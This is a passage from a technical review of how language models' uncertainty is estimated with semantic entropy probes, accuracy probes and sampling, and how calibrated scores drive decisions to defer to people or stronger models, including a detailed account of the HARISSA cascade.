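For each training question, Kossen and colleagues had the model write one greedy answer and stored the hidden state. They then sampled ten more answers and computed the semantic entropy. Logistic regression needs a yes-or-no label, so they split the entropies into low and high at the threshold γ that minimises

Σ_low (Hⱼ − H̄_low)² + Σ_high (Hⱼ − H̄_high)²

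where the first sum covers questions with entropy below γ, the second covers the rest, and H̄ is the average of each group. In other words, the split makes each group as uniform as possible. Take five questions with entropies of 0, 0.3, 0.9, 1.6 and 2.0. A split between 0.3 and 0.9 gives a total of 0.67, while a split between 0.9 and 1.6 gives 0.50, the lowest available. The first three questions get the label "low" and the last two "high". The question with clusters of six, three and one would count as low here, even though the model gave a minority answer four times in ten.

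The choice of threshold mattered little. Splitting the questions into two equal halves worked almost as well, and graded labels did no better than binary ones in early tests.

The probe is then trained like any other linear probe, except that a high score is a reason to defer rather than to answer. It can read either the pre-generation state or an answer state. Training needs no answer key, so a developer could use real queries without graded answers, or questions written by another language model. Producing the training labels takes compute instead of grading. For short answers, Kossen and colleagues used 2,000 questions, which required 20,000 sampled answers and the comparisons between them, but only during training. Measuring the error rate at a given cut-off still requires grading some answers.

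### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

The experiments covered four question-answering datasets: TriviaQA, SQuAD, BioASQ (biomedical questions) and NQ Open (questions people typed into Google). The five models were Llama 2 7B and 70B, Llama 3 70B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini. Some answers were a few words long and others a full sentence.

SEPs predicted whether entropy was high or low with AUROCs of about 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. Probes on hidden states from before generation did only slightly worse than probes on states from the answer, so a probe can largely detect the model's uncertainty before the model writes anything. Later layers worked best for short answers, but middle layers were more often best for full sentences, perhaps because the last layers mainly represent the next word, which may have little to do with the fact in question.

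Predicting entropy is only useful for deferral if it also predicts errors. When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, SEPs predicted errors about as well as accuracy probes, even though SEPs are trained without correctness grades. The average difference ranged from 2.0 AUROC points in favour of accuracy probes to 2.8 points in favour of SEPs, where a point is 0.01.

SEPs outperformed accuracy probes on unfamiliar datasets. Kossen and colleagues trained each probe on one dataset and tested it on the other three. SEPs led by 10.5 points for Mistral 7B, 9.9 for Phi-3 Mini, 7.7 for Llama 2 7B and 6.2 for Llama 3 70B. For Llama 2 70B, they led by 7.9 points in one answer format and 2.2 in the other. (Two figure captions describe training on every dataset except the one tested, but the main text and the appendix's account of the evaluation both describe training on one.) Training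 on a single dataset is a hard test for an accuracy probe, and a developer with graded answers from several sources would normally use them all.

Neither kind of probe performed as well as the methods that sample ten answers at the time of use. The averages also overstate how well a probe on a single hidden state works, because Kossen and colleagues computed them with probes that read the joined states of five adjacent layers. For Llama 2 7B, such a probe reads 20,480 numbers instead of 4,096.

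A retest on newer models is less favourable to SEPs on familiar questions. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, trained both kinds of probe on the pre-generation states of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They also fed the two probes' scores into a small logistic regression. Averaged over the four models, the AUROCs for predicting errors were:

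| Questions | SEP | Accuracy probe | Both probes | Semantic entropy from ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.745 | 0.801 | 0.824 | 0.826 |
| BioASQ | 0.723 | 0.721 | 0.732 | 0.760 |
| MedicalQA | 0.610 | 0.659 | 0.662 | 0.702 |

The accuracy probe beat the SEP on TriviaQA for all four models, though by only 0.004 for Gemma 3 4B. Each test set had about 150 questions, so gaps of a few points for a single model could be chance. Still, a developer who already has grades for the right kind of question has little reason to train a SEP alone. Adding one to an accuracy probe looks more worthwhile, at least on trivia, where the two together scored within 0.002 of sampling ten answers.

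### What the probe responds to

A SEP might predict semantic entropy by recognising topics on which answers tend to vary, rather than by detecting the model's uncertainty. To test this, Kossen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B the same TriviaQA questions with and without the dataset's accompanying passages, which contain the answers. Putting the passages before the questions raised accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The SEP's scores, which had been concentrated around 0.9, also fell, although its training data contained no passages.

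A probe that relied only on the topic of the question would not have reacted this way. However, the probe may just be reacting to the presence of a long passage. Adding irrelevant passages would test this, because the model's uncertainty should then stay high. The starting accuracy of 26% is also odd, since the paper elsewhere reports 64.8% for the same model on TriviaQA with short answers. The difference probably comes from a different prompt or selection of questions.

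The evidence of a shortcut is clearer on BioASQ. For Llama 2 7B, SEPs predicted entropy very well there even from early layers, where the model has done little processing. Kossen and colleagues traced this to the dataset's many yes/no questions. These allow only two meanings, which caps the entropy at 0.69, so a probe can do well just by recognising the form of the question.

This weakness affects deferral whether the system uses the entropy measure or the probe. A model that answers "yes" five times and "no" five times is guessing at random, yet its entropy of 0.69 is lower than the 0.90 of a model that gives the same answer to an open question six times out of ten. A system with one cut-off for both kinds of question will therefore accept the random guess more readily than the better-founded answer. Separate cut-offs for yes/no and open questions would be a simple remedy.

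### Two explanations for better transfer

Kossen and colleagues suggest that SEPs might hold up better on new datasets partly because uncertainty is a property of the model itself. In their view, it should therefore be easier to read from the model's hidden states than correctness, which depends on the outside world and on graders who make mistakes. In support, they note that SEPs predict entropy with higher AUROCs than accuracy probes predict correctness.

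That comparison shows that entropy is easier to predict, but not that a probe trained on it will transfer. BioASQ's yes/no questions make entropy easier to predict for reasons unrelated to uncertainty. Random grading mistakes are also a poor explanation for any advantage in transfer. They would weaken an accuracy probe on its own dataset as much as on others, but the two kinds of probe performed about equally on their own training datasets.

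The other explanation is that accuracy probes learn features specific to their training data. If a model does well on a dataset's geography questions and badly on its film questions, a probe can score well by recognising geography, which won't help on a dataset without such questions. This explanation fits the results better, since it predicts equal performance on familiar data and a gap elsewhere. It also applies to systematic grading mistakes. If the grader tends to reject correct answers that contain long names, an accuracy probe can learn to give such answers lower scores, which helps on the same dataset and hurts on others.

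But a SEP can also learn such features, as the yes/no shortcut shows. SEPs had a particularly large lead on BioASQ, and part of it may come from the yes/no questions, which are low in entropy and easy to guess correctly. A test on BioASQ without those questions would help show how general the advantage is. Kossen and colleagues leave the mechanism to future research.

### Wrong answers that a model repeats

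A model may give the same wrong answer every time. All ten samples then fall into one cluster with a share of 1, so the entropy is 0, as it would be if the model gave the right answer every time. A perfect SEP would give this question the lowest possible score, and the system would return the wrong answer. Training the SEP to predict entropy more accurately can't solve this problem. An imperfect SEP might flag a few of these answers by accident, but a more accurate one would pass them more reliably.

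Suppose a model answers each of 1,000 questions several times. On 500 it gives the same correct answer every time, on 100 it gives the same wrong answer every time, and on the remaining 400 its answers vary. A system that measures entropy and defers everything above zero delivers 600 answers, one in six of them wrong. No stricter cut-off can separate the wrong answers from the correct ones, because all 600 have the same score. Phillips and colleagues found that many of Qwen3 4B's answers on TriviaQA, both correct and incorrect, had an entropy of zero.

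Farquhar and colleagues, who invented semantic entropy, did not aim to detect errors a model has learned from false training data or systematic failures of reasoning. In a statement from the University of Oxford (2024), Farquhar said that the method would not catch consistent mistakes and that the most dangerous failures are confident and systematic.

How much this matters depends on how many errors are of this kind. In 2024 they seemed to be a minority. Farquhar and colleagues point out that semantic entropy beat an accuracy probe, which can in principle learn to spot any kind of error, and infer that arbitrary errors were a principal category for the models they tested. That may be changing. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call a wrong greedy answer a self-consistent error if 15 sampled answers all mean the same thing as it does. They counted such errors in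 Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent ones stayed level or rose slightly, so they made up a larger share of the errors. Tan and colleagues sampled with less randomness than Kossen and colleagues did, which makes answers more alike and probably inflates the count, but this applies to small and large models alike.

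Reasoning may have a similar effect. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) finds that a model's errors become more consistent when it reasons before answering. The paper also cites measurements by Ding (2026) on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. When more than 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, the shared answer was wrong 48% of the time.

Common misconceptions produce the same pattern. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured an average semantic entropy of 0.06 for correct answers and 0.12 for incorrect ones. The maximum possible with the five samples it used is 1.61.

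Missing these errors matters in a system that could have deferred. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated one wrong answer. A second model would therefore usually have given a different answer, or at least inconsistent ones, but a rule based on entropy would not have deferred to it. An accuracy probe may catch such errors because its training labels mark them as wrong. Tan and colleagues found that probes trained on correctness did detect some of them, whereas semantic entropy was close to chance.

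### Probes that read every layer

*Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues, December 2025) returns to correctness labels but changes the classifier. Its method, CLAP, takes the hidden states of all layers at the end of the answer, shrinks each to 128 numbers, and treats the layers as a sequence, like words in a sentence. A small transformer, the type of network that language models use, then learns which layers to draw on for each answer. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the probe has about a million weights, far more than a linear probe but far fewer than the model.

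Suresh and colleagues tested transfer on 20 pairs of training and test sets, drawn from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and three narrow sets of questions about cities, athletes' birth dates and film casts. Averaged over these pairs, CLAP's AUROC was 15% to 45% higher than that of SEPs, depending on the model. These are relative gains, and the largest is possible only if the SEPs scored poorly, because even a perfect probe would improve on an average of 0.7 by only 43%. CLAP's scores could also be low, such as 0.57 on cities with Llama 7B after training on trivia.

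CLAP's gain over an ordinary accuracy probe, a logistic regression on the last layer, was only 0.9% to 6.3%. Dividing CLAP's gains over SEPs by these gains implies that the accuracy probe beat the SEP by roughly 12% to 38% on unfamiliar questions, the opposite of what Kossen and colleagues found. Attention across layers therefore explains little of CLAP's lead over SEPs. On Llama 3.1 8B, the newest model in the test, CLAP did slightly worse than a probe on the layer that had worked best on the training dataset.

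The two studies share TriviaQA and Natural Questions but differ in their models and their other questions, and either difference could affect the results. For instance, in a set made up only of questions about birth dates, the kind of answer varies little, so a probe can't gain much by recognising question types with few possible answers. Whatever the cause, the transfer advantage of SEPs does not always hold.

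Other researchers have used SEPs as parts of larger detectors. *SEReDeEP* (Wang, 2025) presents a detector for models that answer from retrieved documents. It applies a SEP before and after the part of each layer thought to store memorised facts, and treats a large change in the score as a sign that the model is relying on memory instead of the documents. Wang reports accuracy gains of 3% to 10% over an earlier detector that compared token probabilities at the same points.

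### Entropy from fewer samples

SEPs are appealing largely because calculating semantic entropy directly requires sampling several answers to every query. Better statistical methods can reduce the number of samples needed. The standard calculation treats the share of sampled answers with each meaning as that meaning's true probability, which is unreliable with few samples. If a model gives the same answer twice, the calculated entropy is 0, although a third answer might well be different.

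Ciosek and colleagues, at Spotify, use a Bayesian estimate that takes this doubt into account. It begins with a prior belief about how the model's answers are spread over K possible meanings and updates the belief with every sample. In the simplest version, the expected entropy after N samples is

E[H] = ψ(1 + Kα + N) − Σⱼ [(α + cⱼ) / (Kα + N)] ψ(α + cⱼ + 1)

where cⱼ is the number of samples with meaning j, α sets the strength of the prior belief, and ψ is the digamma function, a smooth relative of the logarithm. With three possible meanings and α = 1, two matching answers give an expected entropy of 0.78 instead of 0. Ten matching answers bring it down to 0.47.

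The full version also learns from a small set of prompts how many meanings to expect, and it uses the probability the model gave to each sampled answer. If the model gave its first answer a probability of 0.95, all other meanings share at most 0.05 and the entropy must be low, so even one sample is informative. The method can also keep sampling until its estimate is precise enough, so harder questions get more samples.

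Ciosek and colleagues tested three models on four datasets. With two samples per question, the Bayesian estimate beat the standard discrete one in all 12 combinations, by 0.04 to 0.11 in AUROC. With five samples, the lead shrank to between 0.003 and 0.03. On average, the Bayesian estimate needed 59% as many samples as the standard one to reach the same AUROC.

Ten samples may be too few to estimate semantic entropy accurately. *SENECA* (2026), which proposes another estimator for small samples, notes that the discrete calculation underestimates the true value. For example, a model with 20 equally likely answers has an entropy of 3.00, but an estimate from ten samples cannot exceed 2.30. SEPs learn from labels based on these underestimates. The harm is probably limited, because an estimate only has to fall on the right side of the threshold for its label to be correct. A better estimator could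 also supply better labels, and Ciosek and colleagues say that their approach and SEPs can work together.

These estimators weaken the argument that SEPs save compute, but they don't remove it. On TriviaQA with Llama 3.2 3B, the Bayesian estimate reached an AUROC of 0.77 from two samples, while the SEP that Phillips and colleagues trained for the same model reached 0.72. The set-ups differ too much for a strict comparison, but the results suggest that two extra answers can give a signal at least as good as a SEP's, with no probe to train and no access to hidden states, provided the model's token probabilities are available. A SEP that reads the pre-generation state still takes far less compute to run, because it needs no generated answers.

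## Turning a probe score into a decision to defer

Accuracy probes, semantic entropy probes and repeated sampling all produce a number. A system can calculate its cut-off for that number from how bad a wrong answer would be and how bad a deferral would be.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 and a deferral costs m, and whoever receives a deferred query always gets it right. If the acting model's answer is correct with probability p, delivering it costs 1 − p on average, while deferring costs m. Delivering is at least as cheap when 1 − p ≤ m, which gives the rule

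deliver if p ≥ 1 − m

Researchers call this Chow's rule. Chow described it in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) for pattern-recognition systems that may reject an input instead of classifying it. With m = 0.2, a wrong answer is five times as bad as a deferral, and the cut-off is 0.8. Here is the rule applied to four answers:

| Probability correct | Cost of delivering | Cost of deferring | Decision |
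|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.20 | Deliver |
| 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.20 | Deliver |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Defer |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | Defer |

Deferring the last two gives an expected loss of 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.60, compared with 1.10 for delivering all four and 0.80 for deferring all four. If a wrong answer could harm a patient and the loss from a deferral is only 0.02 times the loss from a wrong answer, the cut-off rises to 0.98 and the system defers all four.

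The exact value of p matters only near the cut-off. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that if the penalty for deferring is 0.2, the decision is the same whether p is 0.88 or 0.96, because both are above 0.8. The rule covers only a single decision, so an agent that makes many in a row needs further guarantees.

### When the person or stronger model also makes mistakes

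Let a be the probability that the person or stronger model gets the query right, and c the price of asking. Deferring now costs (1 − a) + c, so the rule becomes

deliver if p ≥ a − c

*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proves that this rule is optimal for two fixed models. If a is 1 and c is 0.2, the cut-off is 0.8 as before. If a falls to 0.85, the cut-off falls to 0.65, so the system should deliver the answer with p = 0.70. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) states the rule for mistakes of any severity: defer if the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by more than the penalty for asking.

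The value of a can differ from query to query. Suppose the acting model has a 70% chance of answering one question correctly and a 40% chance on another, while a specialist has a 99% chance on the first and a 50% chance on the second. Deferring raises the chance of a correct answer by 0.29 on the first and 0.10 on the second. With c = 0.2, only the first is worth deferring, even though the model is more likely to get it right, so no cut-off on p alone can produce both decisions.

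Jitkrittum and colleagues show that the acting model's confidence is enough to decide when to defer if p and p − a rank queries in the same order. This holds, for example, when the second model is equally reliable on every query. It can fail when the second model is a specialist, or when some questions are so ambiguous that both models are guessing and deferring wastes money. An accuracy probe estimates only p, so a system that defers to a fallible person or model also needs an estimate of a.

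People's reliability also changes over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. If a person's accuracy fell by that much, the cut-off a − c should also fall by 0.11. Mou and colleagues feed a record of the person's recent right and wrong decisions into the deferral rule. The system can update this record only when it defers, because the person never sees the other cases. In tests with simulated experts whose accuracy drifted, their rule worked better than one that ignored time.

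The penalty for deferring can also change. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) adds a penalty for every query waiting in the experts' queue. Suppose the experts are always right, each consultation carries a penalty of 0.1 and each round of waiting adds 0.02. If a deferred query waits five rounds, the total penalty is 0.2 and the cut-off is 0.8. If it waits 15 rounds, the total is 0.4 and the cut-off drops to 0.6. The system should therefore accept less certain answers from the model when the experts are busy.

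### Why a good ranking is not enough

Chow's rule compares p with a threshold set by the loss from deferring, so p has to be a calibrated probability. If a probe scored each of the four answers in the example above at half its true probability, all four scores would be below 0.8, and the system would defer everything, for a total loss of 0.80. An overconfident probe might score the same answers at 0.99, 0.97, 0.93 and 0.85. These scores rank the answers correctly, but they all exceed 0.8, so the system would deliver everything, for a total loss of 1.10.

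A ranking is enough if the share of deferrals is fixed in advance. A team whose staff can check 10% of queries can defer the 10% with the lowest scores. Otherwise, a developer can try many cut-offs on graded answers and keep the one with the lowest total cost, but must repeat the search whenever the costs of errors or deferrals change. With calibrated probabilities, the developer can calculate the new cut-off directly from the new costs.

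A probe's raw scores can be far from calibrated. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to judge whether answers to medical exam questions were correct. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.80 on the style of writing they were trained on. Mishra and colleagues measured expected calibration error much as Kadavath and colleagues did, but used bins of equal width and gave more weight to bins containing more answers. The error averaged 0.341 across the four models and four styles of writing, while a value below 0.05 is conventionally considered good.

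That may seem surprising, since the probes were logistic regressions, which *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) found to be well calibrated without recalibration on most of its eight test problems. But those models were trained on 4,000 examples with at most 200 inputs each, whereas Mishra and colleagues had 800 training statements and hidden states with thousands of entries. With so few examples per weight, a classifier easily overfits, which pushes its scores towards 0 and 1. Three of the four writing styles were also new to the probes.

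### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Platt scaling passes the probe's score f through another sigmoid:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(Af + B))

A and B are fitted to a set of graded answers. Suppose f is the log-odds of the raw score s, ln(s / (1 − s)), and the best fit is A = −0.5 and B = 0. A raw score of 0.99 then becomes 0.91, and a raw score of 0.90 becomes 0.75. With a cut-off of 0.8, the system would deliver the answer with a raw score of 0.90 if it used raw scores, but defers it if it uses the adjusted ones. The adjustment doesn't change the order of the scores, so AUROC stays the same.

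The graded answers must not come from the probe's training data. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana point out that if a probe separates its training examples perfectly, a sigmoid fitted to those examples becomes a step from 0 to 1, which makes the overconfidence worse.

Isotonic regression fits the non-decreasing step function closest to the grades in squared error, without assuming a sigmoid shape. The usual algorithm sorts the graded answers by score and merges neighbours that are out of order, giving them their average grade. Suppose five answers, from the lowest score to the highest, have the grades 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The second and third are out of order, so both get 0.5, and the fitted probabilities are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.

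The method can correct any distortion that preserves the order of the scores, but it overfits easily. In the example, it assigns a probability of 1 based on two answers. *Probability calibration*, a page in the documentation for the scikit-learn software library, recommends the method for more than about 1,000 graded examples and notes that the ties it creates can change AUROC.

Mishra and colleagues had only about 100 statements for calibration. Platt scaling cut the average error from 0.341 to 0.135, while isotonic regression cut it only to 0.234. They also tested on about 100 statements. With so few, chance could give a perfectly calibrated probe an error of around 0.1, so the true error after Platt scaling may be lower than 0.135. With more data, the choice of method matters less. In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026), replacing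 Platt scaling with isotonic regression changed the calibration error by only 0.01 to 0.03.

The probabilities usually still contain some error, so Chow's rule with a single cut-off is no longer optimal. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes a separate cut-off for each class, much like separate cut-offs for yes/no and open questions. Even carefully chosen cut-offs can fail on data unlike the calibration set.

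### Learning when deferral helps

A developer can also train a deferral rule directly on whether deferring would have helped. Gupta and colleagues did this in 2024 for a small model, FLAN-T5 Base, that deferred to FLAN-T5 Large. For tasks with right and wrong answers, they labelled a training query 1 if only the large model was right, and 0 otherwise. Unlike an accuracy probe's label, this label also depends on whether the large model was right.

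The rule's main inputs were quantiles of the small model's token probabilities, such as the lowest probability in the answer or the value that 80% of them fall below. In translations from French, the lowest probability tended to flag repetitions and unreadable characters, while the 80% quantile flagged short, uncertain outputs. No single quantile was best for every task, so Gupta and colleagues trained a small neural network to combine them.

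They then added hidden states, which they call embeddings. One input was the small model's final-layer state, averaged over all tokens, and another was a single state from an early layer of the large model. The table shows the area under the deferral curve, which is the cascade's average accuracy as the share of queries deferred rises from 0 to 100%.

| Deferral rule | TriviaQA | MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | LAMBADA |
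|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.084 | 0.644 | 0.680 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.073 | 0.627 | 0.703 |
| Learned from token probabilities | 0.097 | 0.711 | 0.701 |
| Learned, with hidden states from both models | 0.100 | 0.722 | 0.692 |

On trivia and MNLI, deferring the answers with the lowest probability was worse than deferring at random. Training a deferral rule on token probabilities brought most of the improvement. Adding hidden states helped a little more, except on LAMBADA, where it made the rule worse. The large model's state helped more than the small model's, but using it requires running part of the large model on every query, which reduces the savings.

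Wang, Augenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade-Aware Training of Language Models*, adapted this rule to many tasks at once and found that it did worse than their other baselines. They instead fine-tuned the small model for use in the cascade, leaving out tokens that both models predicted wrongly so that the small model trained on what it could learn. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, this raised the cascade's accuracy by about two percentage points for the same compute.

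### HARISSA: two probes and a person

HARISSA, published by Alkiek and colleagues in September 2026, is a system for organisations that keep their data on their own machines. It combines calibrated probes with a fine-tuned acting model. It has several options for answering a query, ordered from cheapest to most expensive, and can also defer the query to a person. On a device, Qwen3.5-4B can answer directly or reason first. On a server, the options are Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, all answering without extended reasoning.

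Alkiek and colleagues judge the system by its average cost per query:

R = E[e] + λE[T] + μE[d]

Here e is 1 if the system delivers a wrong answer, T is the time taken in seconds, d is 1 if the system defers, and E is the average over queries. The weights λ and μ are in units of one wrong answer, so μ corresponds to m in Chow's rule. A percentage point of accuracy is worth 10 seconds on the device, which makes λ 0.001, and half a second on the server, which makes λ 0.02.

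To prepare the system, Alkiek and colleagues run every option on every training question and grade the answers. They fine-tune the acting model with LoRA so that its hidden states predict these grades, and then fit two kinds of probe. A pre-generation probe estimates the probability pₖ that option k would succeed. An answer probe estimates the probability qₖ that the answer option k has written is correct. Isotonic regression on 552 to 2,091 separate questions calibrates both. The system then handles each query as follows:

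1. Start with the cheapest option. If pₖ is below the skip threshold τ, go to the next option without generating an answer.
2. Otherwise, generate an answer. If qₖ is at least the fall-through threshold τ_f, stop with this answer. If not, discard it and go to the next option.
3. If the system reaches the last option, generate that option's answer whatever its forecast.
4. Deliver the final answer if its q is at least the deferral threshold τ_d. Otherwise, defer the query to the person.

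Suppose τ is 0.6 and both other thresholds are 0.5. For a query on the server, the 2B model's forecast is 0.35, so the system skips that model. The 4B model's forecast is 0.72, but its answer scores only 0.45, so the system discards the answer. The 9B model's forecast is 0.66 and its answer scores 0.81, so the system delivers that answer and never runs the 27B model.

### What each probe contributes

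On the device, the answer probe reached an AUROC of 0.83 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, compared with 0.63 for the pre-generation probe. The gap was smaller on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, where the probes scored 0.92 and 0.81. A text classifier given only the question scored about 0.54 on MedQA but 0.71 to 0.81 on BBH. The wording of a reasoning task therefore partly reveals its difficulty, while success on a medical question depends more on whether the model knows the fact.

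Whether skipping an option saves time depends on how long the next option takes. On MedQA, a direct answer takes 9.8 seconds on average and reasoning takes 81.0. Skipping the direct answer saves 9.8 seconds if the system would have rejected it, but wastes 71.2 seconds if the answer would have passed. Skipping therefore saves time on average only if the chance of rejection is above 88%. A probe with an AUROC of 0.63 can rarely identify questions with that high a chance of rejection. The search on development data gave a skip threshold of 0 for all three tasks, so the device system does not use the pre-generation probe.

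On the server, the 2B model takes 5.8 seconds and the 4B model takes 9.8, so skipping the 2B model saves time if the chance that its answer will be rejected is above 41%. The 2B model gets 54% of MedQA questions wrong, so skipping it is often worthwhile. Without skipping, accuracy fell from 81.8% to 75.5% and latency rose slightly.

### Accuracy and latency without deferral

Alkiek and colleagues compared HARISSA with two other cascades, requiring all three to answer every query. FrugalGPT uses a trained text classifier to score each answer, and Self-REF fine-tunes the acting model to write a confidence token after its answer. MedMCQA is another set of medical exam questions. Each cell gives accuracy, average latency and, in brackets, R, which is calculated from both (lower is better).

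| Method | MedQA | MedMCQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device: direct answer | 78.8%, 9.8 s (0.222) | 63.6%, 7.8 s (0.372) | 82.2%, 5.7 s (0.184) |
| Device: always reason | 86.2%, 81.0 s (0.219) | 68.6%, 66.4 s (0.380) | 90.6%, 44.9 s (0.139) |
| Device: FrugalGPT | 85.6%, 70.6 s (0.215) | 63.9%, 8.7 s (0.370) | 83.2%, 8.2 s (0.176) |
| Device: Self-REF | 84.5%, 45.0 s (0.200) | 66.7%, 33.9 s (0.367) | 85.7%, 12.2 s (0.155) |
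| Device: HARISSA | 85.7%, 33.0 s (0.176) | 68.5%, 38.4 s (0.353) | 88.7%, 11.7 s (0.125) |
| Server: 4B model alone | 78.8%, 9.8 s (0.408) | 63.1%, 7.8 s (0.525) | 82.8%, 5.7 s (0.286) |
| Server: FrugalGPT | 69.4%, 11.4 s (0.534) | 59.7%, 9.9 s (0.601) | 71.4%, 6.8 s (0.422) |
| Server: Self-REF | 69.7%, 11.4 s (0.531) | 59.7%, 9.0 s (0.583) | 71.9%, 7.3 s (0.427) |
| Server: HARISSA | 81.8%, 11.6 s (0.414) | 60.2%, 7.1 s (0.540) | 91.3%, 8.1 s (0.249) |

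In the on-device setting, HARISSA had the lowest cost on every task. Its average accuracy was within a percentage point of that of always reasoning, and its latency was 2.7 times lower. On MedQA, it reasoned on 29% of queries and FrugalGPT on 75%, with almost the same accuracy. The latencies come from a data-centre GPU, so a phone would be slower.

HARISSA's 12-point lead over the other cascades on MedQA makes the server results look better than they are. Both of those cascades always try the 2B model first and often accept its wrong answers, so they are less accurate and slower than the 4B model alone. The 4B model alone also cost slightly less than HARISSA on both medical tasks, at Alkiek and colleagues' prices. HARISSA had a clear advantage only on BBH.

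Small differences in these results may be noise. With a skip threshold of 0, the device system never skips, and it scored 85.7% on MedQA at 33.0 seconds. Yet a version without the skip scored 86.6% at 39.7 seconds. The two versions presumably come from separate training runs.

### Deferring to the person

When deferral is on, the system withholds any final answer whose probability is below τ_d. The last column gives the share of deferred answers that would have been wrong.

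| Setting | Queries deferred | Wrong answers before | Wrong answers after | Deferred answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device, MedQA | 8.7% | 14.3% | 9.7% | 53% |
| Device, MedMCQA | 23.7% | 31.5% | 17.4% | 59% |
| Device, BBH | 4.2% | 11.3% | 7.4% | 93% |
| Server, MedQA | 0% | 18.2% | 18.2% | – |
| Server, MedMCQA | 0% | 39.8% | 39.8% | – |
| Server, BBH | 2.8% | 8.7% | 6.0% | 96% |

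On MedQA, the device system deferred 8.7% of queries and removed 32% of the wrong answers, nearly four times as many as random deferral would have. About half of the deferred answers were correct. If the person is always right, these deferrals are worthwhile as long as each one is less than 0.53 times as bad as a wrong answer.

On the server, the system deferred no queries on the two medical tasks, even though about 40% of its MedMCQA answers were wrong. Alkiek and colleagues set the deferral threshold equal to the fall-through threshold, so the system delivers any answer that scores high enough to stop the cascade. Only queries that reach the last option can go to a person, and on these two tasks none reached the 27B model.

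A separate deferral threshold would fix this. It should reflect the choice between giving a doubtful answer and handing the question to a person, whereas the fall-through threshold reflects the choice between giving that answer and trying the next model. Alkiek and colleagues searched for the fall-through threshold between 0.3 and 0.7 and do not report how bad they consider a deferral relative to a wrong answer. Under Chow's rule, deferral thresholds in that range suit cases where a deferral is 0.3 to 0.7 times as bad as a wrong answer. A hospital that considers a wrong answer five times as bad as a deferral would need a threshold of 0.8.

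Alkiek and colleagues also compared deferral signals at a fixed deferral rate of 10%. On BBH in the on-device setting, the answer probe left wrong answers on 4.9% of queries, compared with 7.6% for sequence likelihood (the probability of the whole answer) and 7.9% for Self-REF's confidence. The probe was best in five of the six combinations of task and setting. The exception was MedMCQA on the server, where it was about one percentage point behind both sequence likelihood and the gap between the model's scores for its top two answer options. Unlike those two signals, the probe was trained on questions from the same task. Isotonic regression also reduced the probe's output to a few distinct scores, which limits the deferral rates a team can choose.

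### Choosing between model sizes

If the answer probes are calibrated, a system might run all four models and deliver the answer with the highest probability. When Alkiek and colleagues tried this, the system reached 89.7% on MedQA, compared with 88.4% for the 27B model alone, at twice the latency. It gained 1.1 points on BBH and lost 1.1 on MedMCQA. Always choosing the best of the four answers would have reached 95.3% on MedQA.

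Alkiek and colleagues explain that each probe is calibrated only for its own model. Suppose the 2B model's answer scores 0.85 and the 27B model's answer scores 0.80. Among the 2B model's answers with that score, 85% are correct. But the choice matters only when the two models disagree, and in those cases the smaller model is probably right much less than 85% of the time. Its probe does not take the larger model's answer as input, so the score cannot reflect the disagreement. A better router would need a probe trained to compare the models, much as Gupta and colleagues trained their rule on cases where only the large model was right.

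Choosing a model by the pre-generation probes alone also worked poorly. It scored 77.3% on MedQA and took 10.1 seconds, which was slightly less accurate and slower than always using the 4B model.

### Results with frozen weights

HARISSA fine-tunes the acting model, so its main results overstate what probes on a frozen model can do. Fine-tuning changed each option's accuracy by at most 1.7 points, but it made correctness easier to read from the hidden states. For direct answers on the device, the answer probe's AUROC rose from 0.716 to 0.840 on MedQA and from 0.752 to 0.914 on BBH. After reasoning, the gain on MedQA was much smaller, from 0.812 to 0.818.

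Alkiek and colleagues also ran the whole policy on the frozen model with newly fitted probes. Accuracy on the device was 2.5 points lower on MedQA, 5.5 on MedMCQA and 2.6 on BBH. On the server, it was 1.3 points lower on MedQA and 1.7 on BBH. It was 7 points higher on MedMCQA, but only because the system chose a setting that took 1.7 times as long.

The device figures can also be compared with the frozen model's two fixed options, always answering directly and always reasoning. This comparison assumes that the frozen model takes as long per answer as the fine-tuned one. With ordinary probes, the policy did clearly better than the better fixed option only on MedQA, where its cost was 0.205 against 0.224. On MedMCQA and BBH, the two costs were almost exactly the same.

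## Probes compared with the model's own report

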